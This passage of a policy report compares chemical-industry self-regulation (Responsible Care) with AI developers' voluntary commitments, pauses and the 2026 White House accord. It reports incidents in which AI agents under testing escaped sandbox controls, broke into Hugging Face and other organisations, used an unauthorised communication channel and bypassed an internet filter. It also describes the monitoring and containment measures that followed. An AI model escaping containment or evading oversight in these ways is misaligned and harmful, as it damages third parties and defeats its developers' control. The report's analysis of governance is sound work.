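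Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The association didn't require an outside check of the report. Its policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote. It had recently begun offering help to slow members, an approach one of its directors called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law partly explains this leniency, because it restricts penalties such as expulsion. Executives from leading companies pressed slower ones at regional meetings, but unlike the heads of nuclear companies, they had no independent inspections to rely on.

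### Comparing members with non-members

King and Lenox evaluated the programme using the Toxic Release Inventory, a public register to which American factories must report their emissions of listed chemicals. They used reports from 1987 to 1996 by 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 companies. Only 130 of these companies were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but members owned about a third of the plants.

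Adding up the pounds emitted would have been misleading, because some chemicals are much more poisonous than others and some plants are much larger. King and Lenox therefore took four steps:

1. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, using the size of accidental spill that a company must report. The threshold is 1 pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much.
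2. For each year and each narrow branch of the industry, they estimated how much a plant with a given number of employees would normally emit.
3. They scored each plant on the gap between its actual and expected emissions.
4. They averaged the scores of each company's plants, giving more weight to larger ones, and measured how the average changed from year to year.

A company counted as improving only if its plants became cleaner relative to similar plants elsewhere. Responsible Care members improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was statistically significant but small compared with the usual year-to-year changes in a company's score.

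King and Lenox then ran a second test that allowed for permanent differences between companies, and the gap was no longer significant. This test was weak because it relied on only the few companies that joined or left during the period. They were therefore cautious about concluding that the programme had slowed members down, but more confident that it hadn't sped them up.

The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over these years, but the improvement accelerated after 1990 only among companies outside Responsible Care. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn attention to those companies. They also acknowledge that members may have reported their emissions more carefully and so looked dirtier than they were.

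### Why companies with poor records join

In 1990, members' plants already emitted more than similar plants owned by other companies. King and Lenox attribute this partly to adverse selection, in which an arrangement attracts the participants its organisers least want because nobody can tell them apart from the rest.

Suppose the reputation a company gains from membership is worth 3, and following the codes costs a clean company 1 and a dirty company 5. If someone checks that members follow the codes, only the clean company will join. If nobody checks, the dirty company can join, change nothing and gain 3. Once outsiders realise that members are no cleaner than other companies, membership loses its value, and the clean company has less reason to follow the codes.

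The poor records could have more innocent explanations. Dirty companies have the most to learn from their competitors, and most of the founding members belonged to the association before it made the programme compulsory, so they can't have joined to benefit from the programme's reputation. The companies that joined between 1991 and 1996 are better evidence of that motive, and they were also dirtier than comparable companies that stayed out. King and Lenox found no sign that adverse selection had driven out clean companies that didn't want to be associated with dirty ones.

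### Did membership make pollution worse?

If dirtier companies are more likely to join, members might have polluted even more without the programme. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to separate the effect of joining from differences between the companies that joined and those that didn't. They used data from 1988 to 2001 on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies.

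To do this, they needed something that made a company more likely to join but had no direct effect on emissions at the plant they were studying. Economists call this an instrumental variable. One they used was the circumstances of the company's other plants. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier version of the paper, gives the example of Dow Chemical. Local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might persuade Dow to join, which would bring its Louisiana plant into the programme without otherwise affecting that plant's emissions.

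The published version estimates that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, so an increase of that size would cancel nearly four years of reductions.

The estimate is uncertain. In the earlier version, which covered 2,735 plants, the average effect on pollution per employee was not statistically significant, and plausible values ranged from a 2 percent reduction to a 12 percent increase. The method also assumes that one plant's improvements don't make it much cheaper for the same company's other plants to cut pollution, which is questionable for a programme meant to spread good practice. The evidence that Responsible Care failed to reduce pollution is much stronger than the evidence that the programme increased it.

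The estimates differ partly because the two pairs of researchers treated companies' decisions to join differently. In the earlier version of Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's paper, members polluted roughly 20 percent more per employee than non-members without a correction for this decision, and only 3 to 5 percent more with it. Most of the gap therefore reflected which companies had joined. King and Lenox did not make this correction in their main comparison.

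King and Lenox also measured plant size differently from Gamper-Rabindran and Finger. They had employee numbers for 1996 and estimated earlier years from the changes in production that plants had reported. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger considered those reports unreliable, because a plant whose output had fallen by a fifth might enter 0.8, 8 or 80. Such errors make a real difference between members and non-members harder to detect.

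### Accidents and catastrophes

The same two researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, found a more encouraging result for accidents in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* They counted 304 accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital, at 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001. The table gives their estimates of accident rates at members' plants with and without the programme.

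| Accidents per 100 member plants a year | Without the programme | With the programme |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents | 4.31 | 1.32 |
| Chemical leaks, fires and explosions, or breaches of safety rules related to the codes | 6.70 | 0.95 |
| Fatal accidents | 1.10 | 0.50 |

The estimated overall reduction is 69 percent, but there are good reasons to doubt its size. Members had more accidents than non-members, 1.59 per 100 plants a year against 1.12, so the estimate depends on the claim that members would have had nearly four times as many accidents as non-members without the programme. The second row also covers only some of the accidents in the first, so its true rate can't be higher. The first two reductions are significant only at the 10 percent level, a looser standard than usual, and the reduction in fatal accidents isn't significant. Matching members' plants with similar plants outside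 the programme gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

Still, the programme plausibly did more to improve safety than to reduce pollution. A company that prevents an explosion saves its own equipment and lowers its insurance and legal costs, and it can often do so by getting managers to pay more attention. Cutting emissions may require expensive new equipment, and most of the benefit goes to people outside the company. The two firms in the earlier example ignored harm to outsiders in the same way.

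Routine emissions and accidents of this kind do not show whether the programme made another Bhopal less likely. Suppose the chance of such a disaster is 1 in 100,000 per plant per year. The accident study covered about 7,900 years of operation at members' plants, so the chance of seeing no disaster would be about 92 percent, or about 96 percent if the programme halved the risk. A record without disasters would therefore be almost no evidence of whether the programme had worked. Emissions are a poor substitute measure because a plant can release very little in normal operation and still have a badly maintained tank of poisonous gas.

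### A better reputation without less pollution

Barnett and King measured how much one company's accident hurt others. They tracked the share prices of other companies with chemical operations for five days after each of 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000, excluding Bhopal because it was so extreme. Before Bhopal, an average accident reduced the share prices of companies in the same branch of the industry by about 0.3 percent. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, the loss was about 1.1 percent, and after the programme began it was negligible.

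Barnett and King tested whether fading memories of Bhopal could explain the change, but found no significant gradual decline over time. They also found that the programme protected the industry because accidents at members' plants did less damage to the rest of it. Companies outside the programme benefited as much as members did, so they could free-ride on its reputation.

Barnett and King think the programme worked mainly through communication. Members gave thousands of plant tours, and the association spent millions of dollars on advertising. After visiting an Exxon plant, one city manager said he no longer had his earlier fears because the company had been open about its precautions. Barnett and King didn't measure how much members communicated, so their explanation is unproven.

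Investors may also have been right to worry less, if members' plants had become safer. But members were not reducing their pollution any faster than other companies, so the programme could protect the industry's reputation without reducing pollution. Unlike overfishing, public distrust is a problem that a trade association can address by changing what people think.

### Outside certification

In 2002, after Lenox presented further research on the programme, industry spokesman Terry Yosie replied that the association had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and now required outside verification of a new security programme (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, Duke Chronicle, 2002). From 2005, members had to have an outside party certify their management systems. Basta, writing in the trade press, called the programme's evolution "remarkable" for its compulsory compliance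 and auditing. King has written for the Tuck School of Business that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox helped the programme achieve its promise.

Later evidence gives little support to that optimism. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) compared changes at members' plants with changes at other plants, using data on 1,136 plants between 1996 and 2010. It found no statistically significant effect of certification on the likelihood or severity of accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) found no discernible average effect on emissions either. Because serious accidents are rare, researchers could have missed a small benefit, but they should have detected a large one.

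One likely reason is that the auditors certified management systems. An auditor can confirm that a company sets goals, trains its staff and keeps records, but a company with modest goals can pass the audit and go on polluting as before.

### When do companies keep such promises?

In a 2010 study of American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act, Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found that plants which had promised to police themselves were more likely to do so if regulators were closely watching them and their competitors. Plants were also more likely to follow through if they had promised without an explicit threat of punishment, and less likely if they had a history of breaking the rules. The threat of regulation may therefore be more effective at getting companies to promise to police themselves than at making them do it.

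Responsible Care attracted companies with worse records than their competitors, and regulators seem to have watched members less closely in at least one respect, which helps to explain the programme's poor results on pollution. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that members received fewer planned workplace safety inspections than non-members, and possibly more lenient ones. Members were about as likely as other companies to be inspected at all, because accidents and complaints also lead to inspections, but planned inspections are the ones that can find problems before anyone complains. If regulators took membership as a sign of good conduct, they reduced the pressure on members to keep their promises.

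Gunningham (1994) had already argued in *Policing Pollution* that the programme's weaknesses called for a greater role for outsiders. King and Lenox later proposed penalties imposed by "informed outsiders", who would be independent of the industry but know enough to judge individual companies. They thought outsiders would find it difficult to learn this much. They could test Responsible Care only because American law required factories to report their emissions publicly, and they thought a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries.

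## What have AI developers agreed among themselves, and have they kept to it?

AI developers have agreed to test their models, publish safety policies and hire outside auditors. By early December 2026 they had not publicly agreed to jointly stop or slow training, though OpenAI and Anthropic had each paused some of their own work. Companies have kept their older promises unevenly, and outsiders cannot check some of the most important ones.

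### Promises made up to 2024

In September 2016 Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that later included universities and campaign groups. It publishes guidance on responsible practice, but members that ignore the guidance face no penalty.

In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a model that writes text, because it feared people would use it to produce misleading text in bulk. It released increasingly large versions over the following months and the full one in November. No other developer had agreed to do the same, and in August two recent Brown University graduates published their own copy of the full-sized model, three months before OpenAI released its own.

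The first commitments shared by most of the leading companies came in July 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises to the White House:

1. test models before release, partly with outside experts
2. share information about risks with one another and with governments
3. protect the weights of unreleased models (the learned numbers that make a model work) from theft
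4. make it easy for outsiders to report weaknesses
5. develop ways of marking AI-generated content, such as watermarks
6. report publicly on what their models can and can't do
7. do research on harms to society, such as bias
8. build AI that helps with problems such as disease and climate change

Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024. A few days after the first seven signed, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for safety research and sharing good practice. Amazon and Meta joined it in 2024.

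At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from several countries, including China, went somewhat further. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, defining the level of risk it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't keep the risk below that level. This is the closest the industry has come to a joint promise to stop. But each company set its own level and judged for itself whether its models had reached it. Some signatories published nothing by the deadline.

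Some people who promoted commitments like these hoped that once several companies had adopted a safeguard, governments would find it easier to require it of everyone. They never expected the commitments to be unbreakable.

### How well did companies keep the 2023 commitments?

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored all 16 companies against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments, giving credit only for publicly disclosed conduct. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over 50 percent. Companies did worst on the security of model weights, with an average of 17 percent. Eleven scored zero in that area, so the other five averaged about 54 percent.

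A zero doesn't prove that a company left its weights unprotected, because companies have good reason not to publish details that would help a thief. A company with excellent but secret security would score the same as one with none. A company can also score high by disclosing a lot, whether or not it is safe. AI has no equivalent of the public emissions register that researchers used to test Responsible Care.

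The scores still matter, because companies made these promises to reassure the public, and promises that nobody can check may attract careless companies, as Responsible Care seems to have done.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Several companies have reserved the right to relax their safeguards if a competitor doesn't match them. In April 2025, OpenAI added such a clause to its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling severe risks. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It promised to confirm first that the danger had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

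Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally committed the company to pause training if its models became dangerous faster than its safeguards improved. A note in the 2024 version allowed weaker safeguards if a competitor was about to develop equally dangerous models without equivalent safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the pledge to pause. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies more on published risk reports and plans for safety work.

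The argument for such clauses is that if a careful company stops alone, it may leave the field to less careful ones. The two firms in the earlier example had the same problem. A firm can avoid it by promising caution only if its rival is cautious too, provided it can see what the rival is doing. If both firms make this promise and can check on each other, both can be cautious and end up better off.

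But both firms also keep their promises if neither is ever cautious. A promise to pause only with a large lead is weaker still, because it can apply to at most one company at a time. If the leading companies are only a few months apart, it may not apply to any of them.

Anthropic returned to the subject in June 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the company wanted the world to have the "option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development and planned to help build the systems for a credible slowdown. A day earlier, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments must set the rules, rather than companies acting alone. According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical blog post, Anthropic would pause only if its frontier competitors verifiably did the same. The blog later called this a pledge Anthropic would never have to keep, because at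 least one rival would always refuse.

That prediction may be right, but the condition isn't unreasonable in itself. Frédéric Joliot set a similar condition for a pact on fission secrecy, which was impossible to meet because of the German laboratories. Anthropic's condition would be easier to meet if it covered only a few American companies, and much harder if it covered Chinese ones.

### The July incidents and the first pauses

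In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of their safeguards reduced. The models were running as agents, which can take many steps on their own. They got around the controls meant to isolate them, compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Diario TI's *Dario Amodei advierte sobre los riesgos de la IA*, an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised channel and about 700 had taken part in the attack. METR warned that the volume and complexity of the data limited its analysis. Hugging Face was the victim, although some press reports later described the episode as a joint project or experiment of the two companies.

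Anthropic disclosed its own incidents at the end of July, saying that its models had breached three real organisations during evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company had turned off the models' usual cyber safeguards for these tests, and that in one case an outside party's test environment was misconfigured.

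The companies had promised the White House in 2023 that they would test their models for dangerous abilities, and these incidents happened during such tests. So a company can keep a promise to test and still harm outsiders, if the promise doesn't cover how it contains the model during the test.

Both companies then tightened their controls in similar ways, though each chose its own measures. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had new tools to alert its safety teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and to pause the model automatically if nobody had resolved the alert by then. Anthropic built a system that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test environment and alerts a human. It also cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default.

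The same was true of the first training pauses. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks. In this kind of training, a model learns from rewards for good results. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. About 150 of its product engineers had moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old job.

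Axios pointed out that neither company was stopping. The leading developers had chosen the milder word "pacing" and signed a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". The letter was evidence that they shared a position, but it can't have set a common limit on training, because Anthropic's chief executive was still asking for one two weeks later.

### Amodei's September essay and the replies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued that developers should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. His two main reasons were that AI was starting to help build its own successors and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what badly behaved agents could do. According to Financial Express's *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026), he believed that an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce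 the risk if companies used the time well.

The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan:

1. Each frontier developer would give a team of outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models.
2. Frontier developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
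3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. The evaluators would be able to publish their conclusions without the company's editorial control, except over some confidential or sensitive information. Only the second step would restrain companies jointly, and Amodei acknowledged that some of it would be legally difficult without government support. An agreement between competitors to improve their products more slowly is the kind that antitrust law is meant to prevent.

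Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied the same day that he agreed about pacing and that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators, with details to follow. His promise to match one measure resembles the way StarKist's competitors copied its tuna policy. Elon Musk, who controls xAI, wrote that Amodei was right but promised nothing specific. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither reply endorsed the full plan. In November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators.

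Diario TI noted a more basic gap in the essay, which contained no timetable, no limit on computing power and no common measure of how much each laboratory should slow down. Even a company that fully agreed with the essay couldn't have known what it had to do.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questioned whether the industry should police itself. He agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives could cause a race to the bottom, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. This is a fair reason for suspicion, since a slowdown that applied equally to everyone would tend to preserve the leader's advantage. It is a weaker objection to the embedded evaluators, who would make it harder for Anthropic to hide its failings.

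OpenAI paused again before the end of September, announcing that it would stop all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. The Press Trust of India reported that this came after an agent in a training run got past an internet filter on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press connected the pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had added enough safeguards.

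### Anthropic delays its next model

In the next pause, Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, from November to January (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 30 November 2026). In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei said the company wanted to improve the security of its model weights and the alignment of its models, meaning how reliably they behave as intended. He said no incident had prompted the delay.

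Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead (about 13 weeks), a six-week delay could erase nearly half of it. The actual loss is probably smaller. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that small-scale research continued during the delay, and Anthropic released improved versions of two existing models on 9 November.

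The company announced at the same time that it had moved dozens of technical staff from building models to safety and related work, and was moving more than 100 others. It was also testing a 14-day waiting period after it finished training any model that advanced the state of the art. During that period, it could use the model for safety and security research, but not for research meant to make the next generation more capable. Amodei wanted a law requiring every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

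Outsiders cannot easily verify whether any of this happened as described. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when training starts, and that the company alone decides when its security is good enough. Anthropic also decides which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from the 14-day wait.

The same post cites a filing from 26 October, before Anthropic's shares began trading, in which the company told investors it had chosen to delay training a new model for more than a month. A false statement in such a filing can lead to lawsuits and penalties, so the company probably did postpone something. But the law protects investors only against being misled about the business, so they have no particular claim if the company resumes training with poor safeguards, provided it has described the risk.

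The delay was also partly in Anthropic's own interest, because better security protects the public but also keeps competitors from using stolen weights to copy the company's most valuable product. OpenAI's pauses followed incidents that had damaged its own systems or exposed it to blame. Such pauses are real restraint and may have prevented further harm, but they aren't strong evidence that a company would give up revenue to protect outsiders when its own interests didn't require it. Anthropic's work on alignment comes closer to being such evidence, though customers also want models that behave as intended.

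These pauses were unilateral. When OpenAI stopped training in August and September, its rivals didn't have to stop too, and they had no right to object when it started again. The molecular biologists of 1974, by contrast, asked every laboratory to put off the same experiments until the same meeting, so nobody fell behind by complying. An AI company that pauses alone can lose ground to its rivals every week, which gives it a reason to keep the pause short.

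*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that restraint can start without an agreement, through a "race to the top" in which one company adopts a good practice and others copy it to compete. Amodei tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which practice made them choose Anthropic. When a few of them do this, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi agrees that the mechanism usually has good effects, but worries that candidates may name a practice merely to fit in, which would give rivals a false idea of its importance. He also considers even the best current standard far too low, so he doubts that setting it justifies racing towards more powerful AI.

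The mechanism is plausible for evaluators or published policies, which cost little and may attract staff. It is less plausible for slower training, because a company that copies a rival's delay gives up the chance to catch up. No other developer had announced a matching delay by early December.

Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published their own essay within hours of Amodei's. Mathur (2026) compared the two in *AI's familiar chorus, 2048-bit RSA and agentic shopping isn't for everyone*. Amodei wanted government agencies to set thresholds and to have the power to block training, while Altman and Brockman called for companies to demonstrate safeguards before crossing successive levels of capability and didn't discuss regulation. The companies hadn't turned their similar positions into common rules. Mathur also complained that no AI company had followed through on its public position during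 2026, which goes too far given the pauses he lists.

Other critics thought the delay too short to matter. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026) argued that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development. The United States' lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland concluded that an international deal was probably necessary. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wanted to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try to negotiate such a deal. Amodei considers a general pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build the most powerful AI first.

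### The White House accord

At a White House meeting on 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that was the year's broadest joint commitment. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, took it as a sign that the United States would stick to self-regulation for the major developers.

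At first the accord had no dates. The companies agreed on dates at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026). SpaceX attended in place of xAI, which it now owns.

| Commitment of 29 September | Dates agreed on 3 December |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use | Announce a process for introducing them by 31 December 2026, and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
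| An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent external auditor or evaluator that checks the same controls | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent committee of the board that oversees both sets of reports | "Aim" to have it meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

The controls are supposed to cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that gain access to computer systems in unintended ways, as happened in July. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which a planned industry standards body is also meant to do.

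According to a Mondaq legal commentary, the accord isn't legally binding, it has no penalties, and no federal agency supervises it. It also doesn't specify who qualifies as an independent auditor, how auditors should test the controls or what the board committee must do if they find a serious problem. Companies can choose and pay their own auditors and don't have to publish the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn its steps into law over time.

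The December dates fill only some of these gaps. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, points out that a company still faces no penalty for missing one. A company can meet the first deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, before the auditor has examined anything. The minimum standards are due a month later, so an auditor hired in December may have no agreed standards to check against until the end of January. The standards are also internal, so each of the six companies could end up with a different minimum.

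The accord improves on the 2023 commitments in one respect. An external auditor could examine security measures that a company has good reason to keep secret, whereas Wang and colleagues had to score companies on what the companies chose to disclose. Audits would help in this area, where most companies scored zero, if auditors get enough access and the public learns at least whether a company passed.

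None of the four commitments limits how fast a company may train or release models. The accord also leaves out Amazon and Microsoft, which had both signed in 2023, and every developer outside the United States. The first deadline had not arrived by early December, so nobody could yet say whether the signatories were keeping to the accord. Amodei signed it but, according to Mathur, wrote weeks later that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution.

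Companies also backed a more general text the day after the task force met. The National reports that King Charles III launched the Dumfries House Principles for AI at Buckingham Palace on 4 December, with executives from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon present. One principle is that developers and deployers should share "proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". Like many of the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017, it doesn't specify what a company should change. The Dumfries House Principles also aren't meant to shape future regulation.

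### Did developers agree to withhold cryptographic discoveries?

OpenAI and Anthropic have probably kept some findings about encryption secret, but there is no public evidence that they agreed with each other to do so. Reports describe separate decisions by the companies and a request from a government agency.

The episode began with research that Anthropic did publish, four papers on lattice cryptography released on 30 November. Lattice cryptography is a mathematical method behind some of the encryption designed to withstand future quantum computers. Mint's *Anthropic's AI research rattles encryption debate* explains that the work concerned the problems underlying two American standards, one for establishing secret keys and one for digital signatures. Anthropic said that its results had lowered its long-term confidence in both standards but posed no practical threat to systems in use. Rumours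 that an AI company had broken RSA-2048, a method that protects much of the internet, had no confirmed basis.

On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies posed a significant threat to cryptographic systems. The NSA and two other government bodies also said that recent advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". In The Standard's *'Do not ignore this'*, Reuters couldn't reconcile the two statements. It quoted Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, who said his company had received a briefing on something important and couldn't yet give all the details.

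In OpenAI's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*, issued that evening, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle urge organisations to move to the newer encryption standards as soon as possible. The companies don't promise to withhold results, pause research or show one another their findings before publication, and the statement places no other restriction on them.

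As summarised by Faisal (2026) in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the *Financial Times* attributed the NSA's warning to unpublished breakthroughs at OpenAI and Anthropic, not to the papers of 30 November. The *New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked both companies weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency. Neither the NSA nor the companies had confirmed or denied the request.

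Cornelißen (2026), in *NSA bat OpenAI und Anthropic um Forschungspause*, adds that OpenAI had reportedly sealed off its cryptography research inside the company before the request. If so, OpenAI acted on its own before the government asked both companies for something similar. In 1940 American officials told the physicists to organise their own censorship, whereas here the NSA seems to have proposed the arrangement and included itself in it. Even if both companies agreed, each would have an agreement with the government, not with the other company.

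Researchers have formed a new Cryptography Incident Review Group, which is preparing to review code-breaking discoveries, according to The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge*. The group might eventually do for cryptography what Gregory Breit's committee did for fission. But Breit had the journals' cooperation, and no AI developer has publicly agreed to submit its findings to the group or to wait for its judgement before publishing.

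## Does AI development meet the conditions under which earlier efforts began and lasted?

AI development meets most of the conditions under which earlier efforts began, but few of those under which they lasted. By late 2026 the danger was vivid, politicians were threatening regulation, and a handful of companies trained the most capable models. But nobody outside those companies was both able and willing to penalise a developer that broke its commitments, and AI companies lose more by waiting than biologists did in 1974.

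Loke identified salient risks, the shadow of hierarchy (the threat of government rules), a small field, support from gatekeepers and support from credentialed scientists as five factors that seem to make self-governance more likely. Loke thought no single factor was decisive, and found that the most successful efforts had nearly all of them to a high degree. The table applies the factors to Loke's six cases, to the nuclear and chemical programmes, and to AI. L marks judgements from Loke's discussion, R marks those from Joseph Rees's history of nuclear inspection, and A marks this report's own.

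| Case | Salient risk | Shadow of hierarchy | Small field | Gatekeepers | Credentialed supporters | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission secrecy | Strong (L) | Absent (L) | Strong (L) | Strong (L) | Strong (L) | High (L) |
| Asilomar | Strong (L) | Strong (L) | Strong (L) | Strong (L) | Strong (L) | High (L) |
| Biology journals | Strong (L) | Strong (L) | Weak (A) | Strong (L) | Strong (A) | Low to moderate (L) |
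| Synthetic biologists | Strong (A) | Strong (L) | Partial (A) | Absent (L) | Strong (A) | None (L) |
| DNA order screening | Strong (A) | Strong (L) | Strong (L) | Strong (L) | Weak (A) | Moderate (A) |
| Nanotechnology codes | Weak (L) | Partial (A) | Weak (A) | Weak (A) | Partial (A) | None (L) |
| Nuclear inspection | Strong (A) | Strong (R) | Strong (A) | Strong (A) | Weak (A) | Fairly high (A) |
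| Responsible Care | Strong (A) | Partial (A) | Weak (A) | Weak (A) | Weak (A) | Low on pollution, unclear on accidents (A) |
| AI, late 2026 | Strong (A) | Strong but uncertain (A) | Partial (A) | Weak (A) | Partial (A) | Too early to judge (A) |

The risk was highly salient in seven of the eight historical cases, so salience can't explain why some efforts went better than others. It may still be necessary, because nanotechnology, the one case where the risk wasn't highly salient, achieved little. Field size matches the outcomes best, since the four better efforts were the only ones in small fields. The presence of gatekeepers matches them almost as well. The exception is the journals, which could refuse papers but rarely did.

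A reader of Loke's post suggested turning the ratings into numbers and testing which factors correlate with success, but eight cases are too few. A factor that is strong in four cases by chance has a 1 in 70 probability of matching the four better efforts exactly. With five such unrelated factors, the chance of at least one exact match is about 7 percent. Raters who already know how an effort ended are also likely to find the pattern they expect.

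### Salient risk

Loke observes that in the successful cases, something happened that made the danger plausible. For the physicists it was the war, and for the biologists it was Berg's research and a new treaty that created a strong norm against biological weapons. The accidents at Three Mile Island and Bhopal had the same effect on the nuclear and chemical industries. The journals and the synthetic biologists also acted after such an event, the anthrax attacks, but changed very little.

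AI developers had not experienced a comparable event by 2023, when the Future of Life Institute proposed its six-month halt. Vermeer writes that people promptly ignored the proposal, including many who had signed it. He thinks the outcome might be different after an incident that made the public starkly aware of catastrophic risks, though a pause might still need a trusted organisation to bring the parties to agreement.

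The summer of 2026 was a partial test. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work. But each company chose its own terms, and no organisation took the role that the National Academy of Sciences had in 1974.

Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll from November's midterm elections in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their choice. The question did not separate AI from data centres, which use a great deal of power and water. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, so much of their concern may have little to do with models that escape control.

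Drawing on the cases, Loke suggested connecting "near-term" issues, such as data privacy and algorithmic bias, with long-term dangers, and identifying in advance the warning signs that might prompt people to act. One commenter replied that the cases show that salience matters, but not that Loke's approach is the best way to create it. The commenter said advocates could instead try to make people care directly about the extreme risks. Because nuclear and biological dangers are more violent and dramatic than privacy or bias, the commenter argued, the cases may even favour stressing the dramatic side of AI risk.

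Another commenter thought the connection useful where two problems are similar. For example, it is hard to tell what a parole system based on machine learning relies on, and the goals of a much more capable system could be hard to identify for the same reason. But glossing over differences could put off listeners who notice them and lead others to assume that solving today's problems will also solve the later ones.

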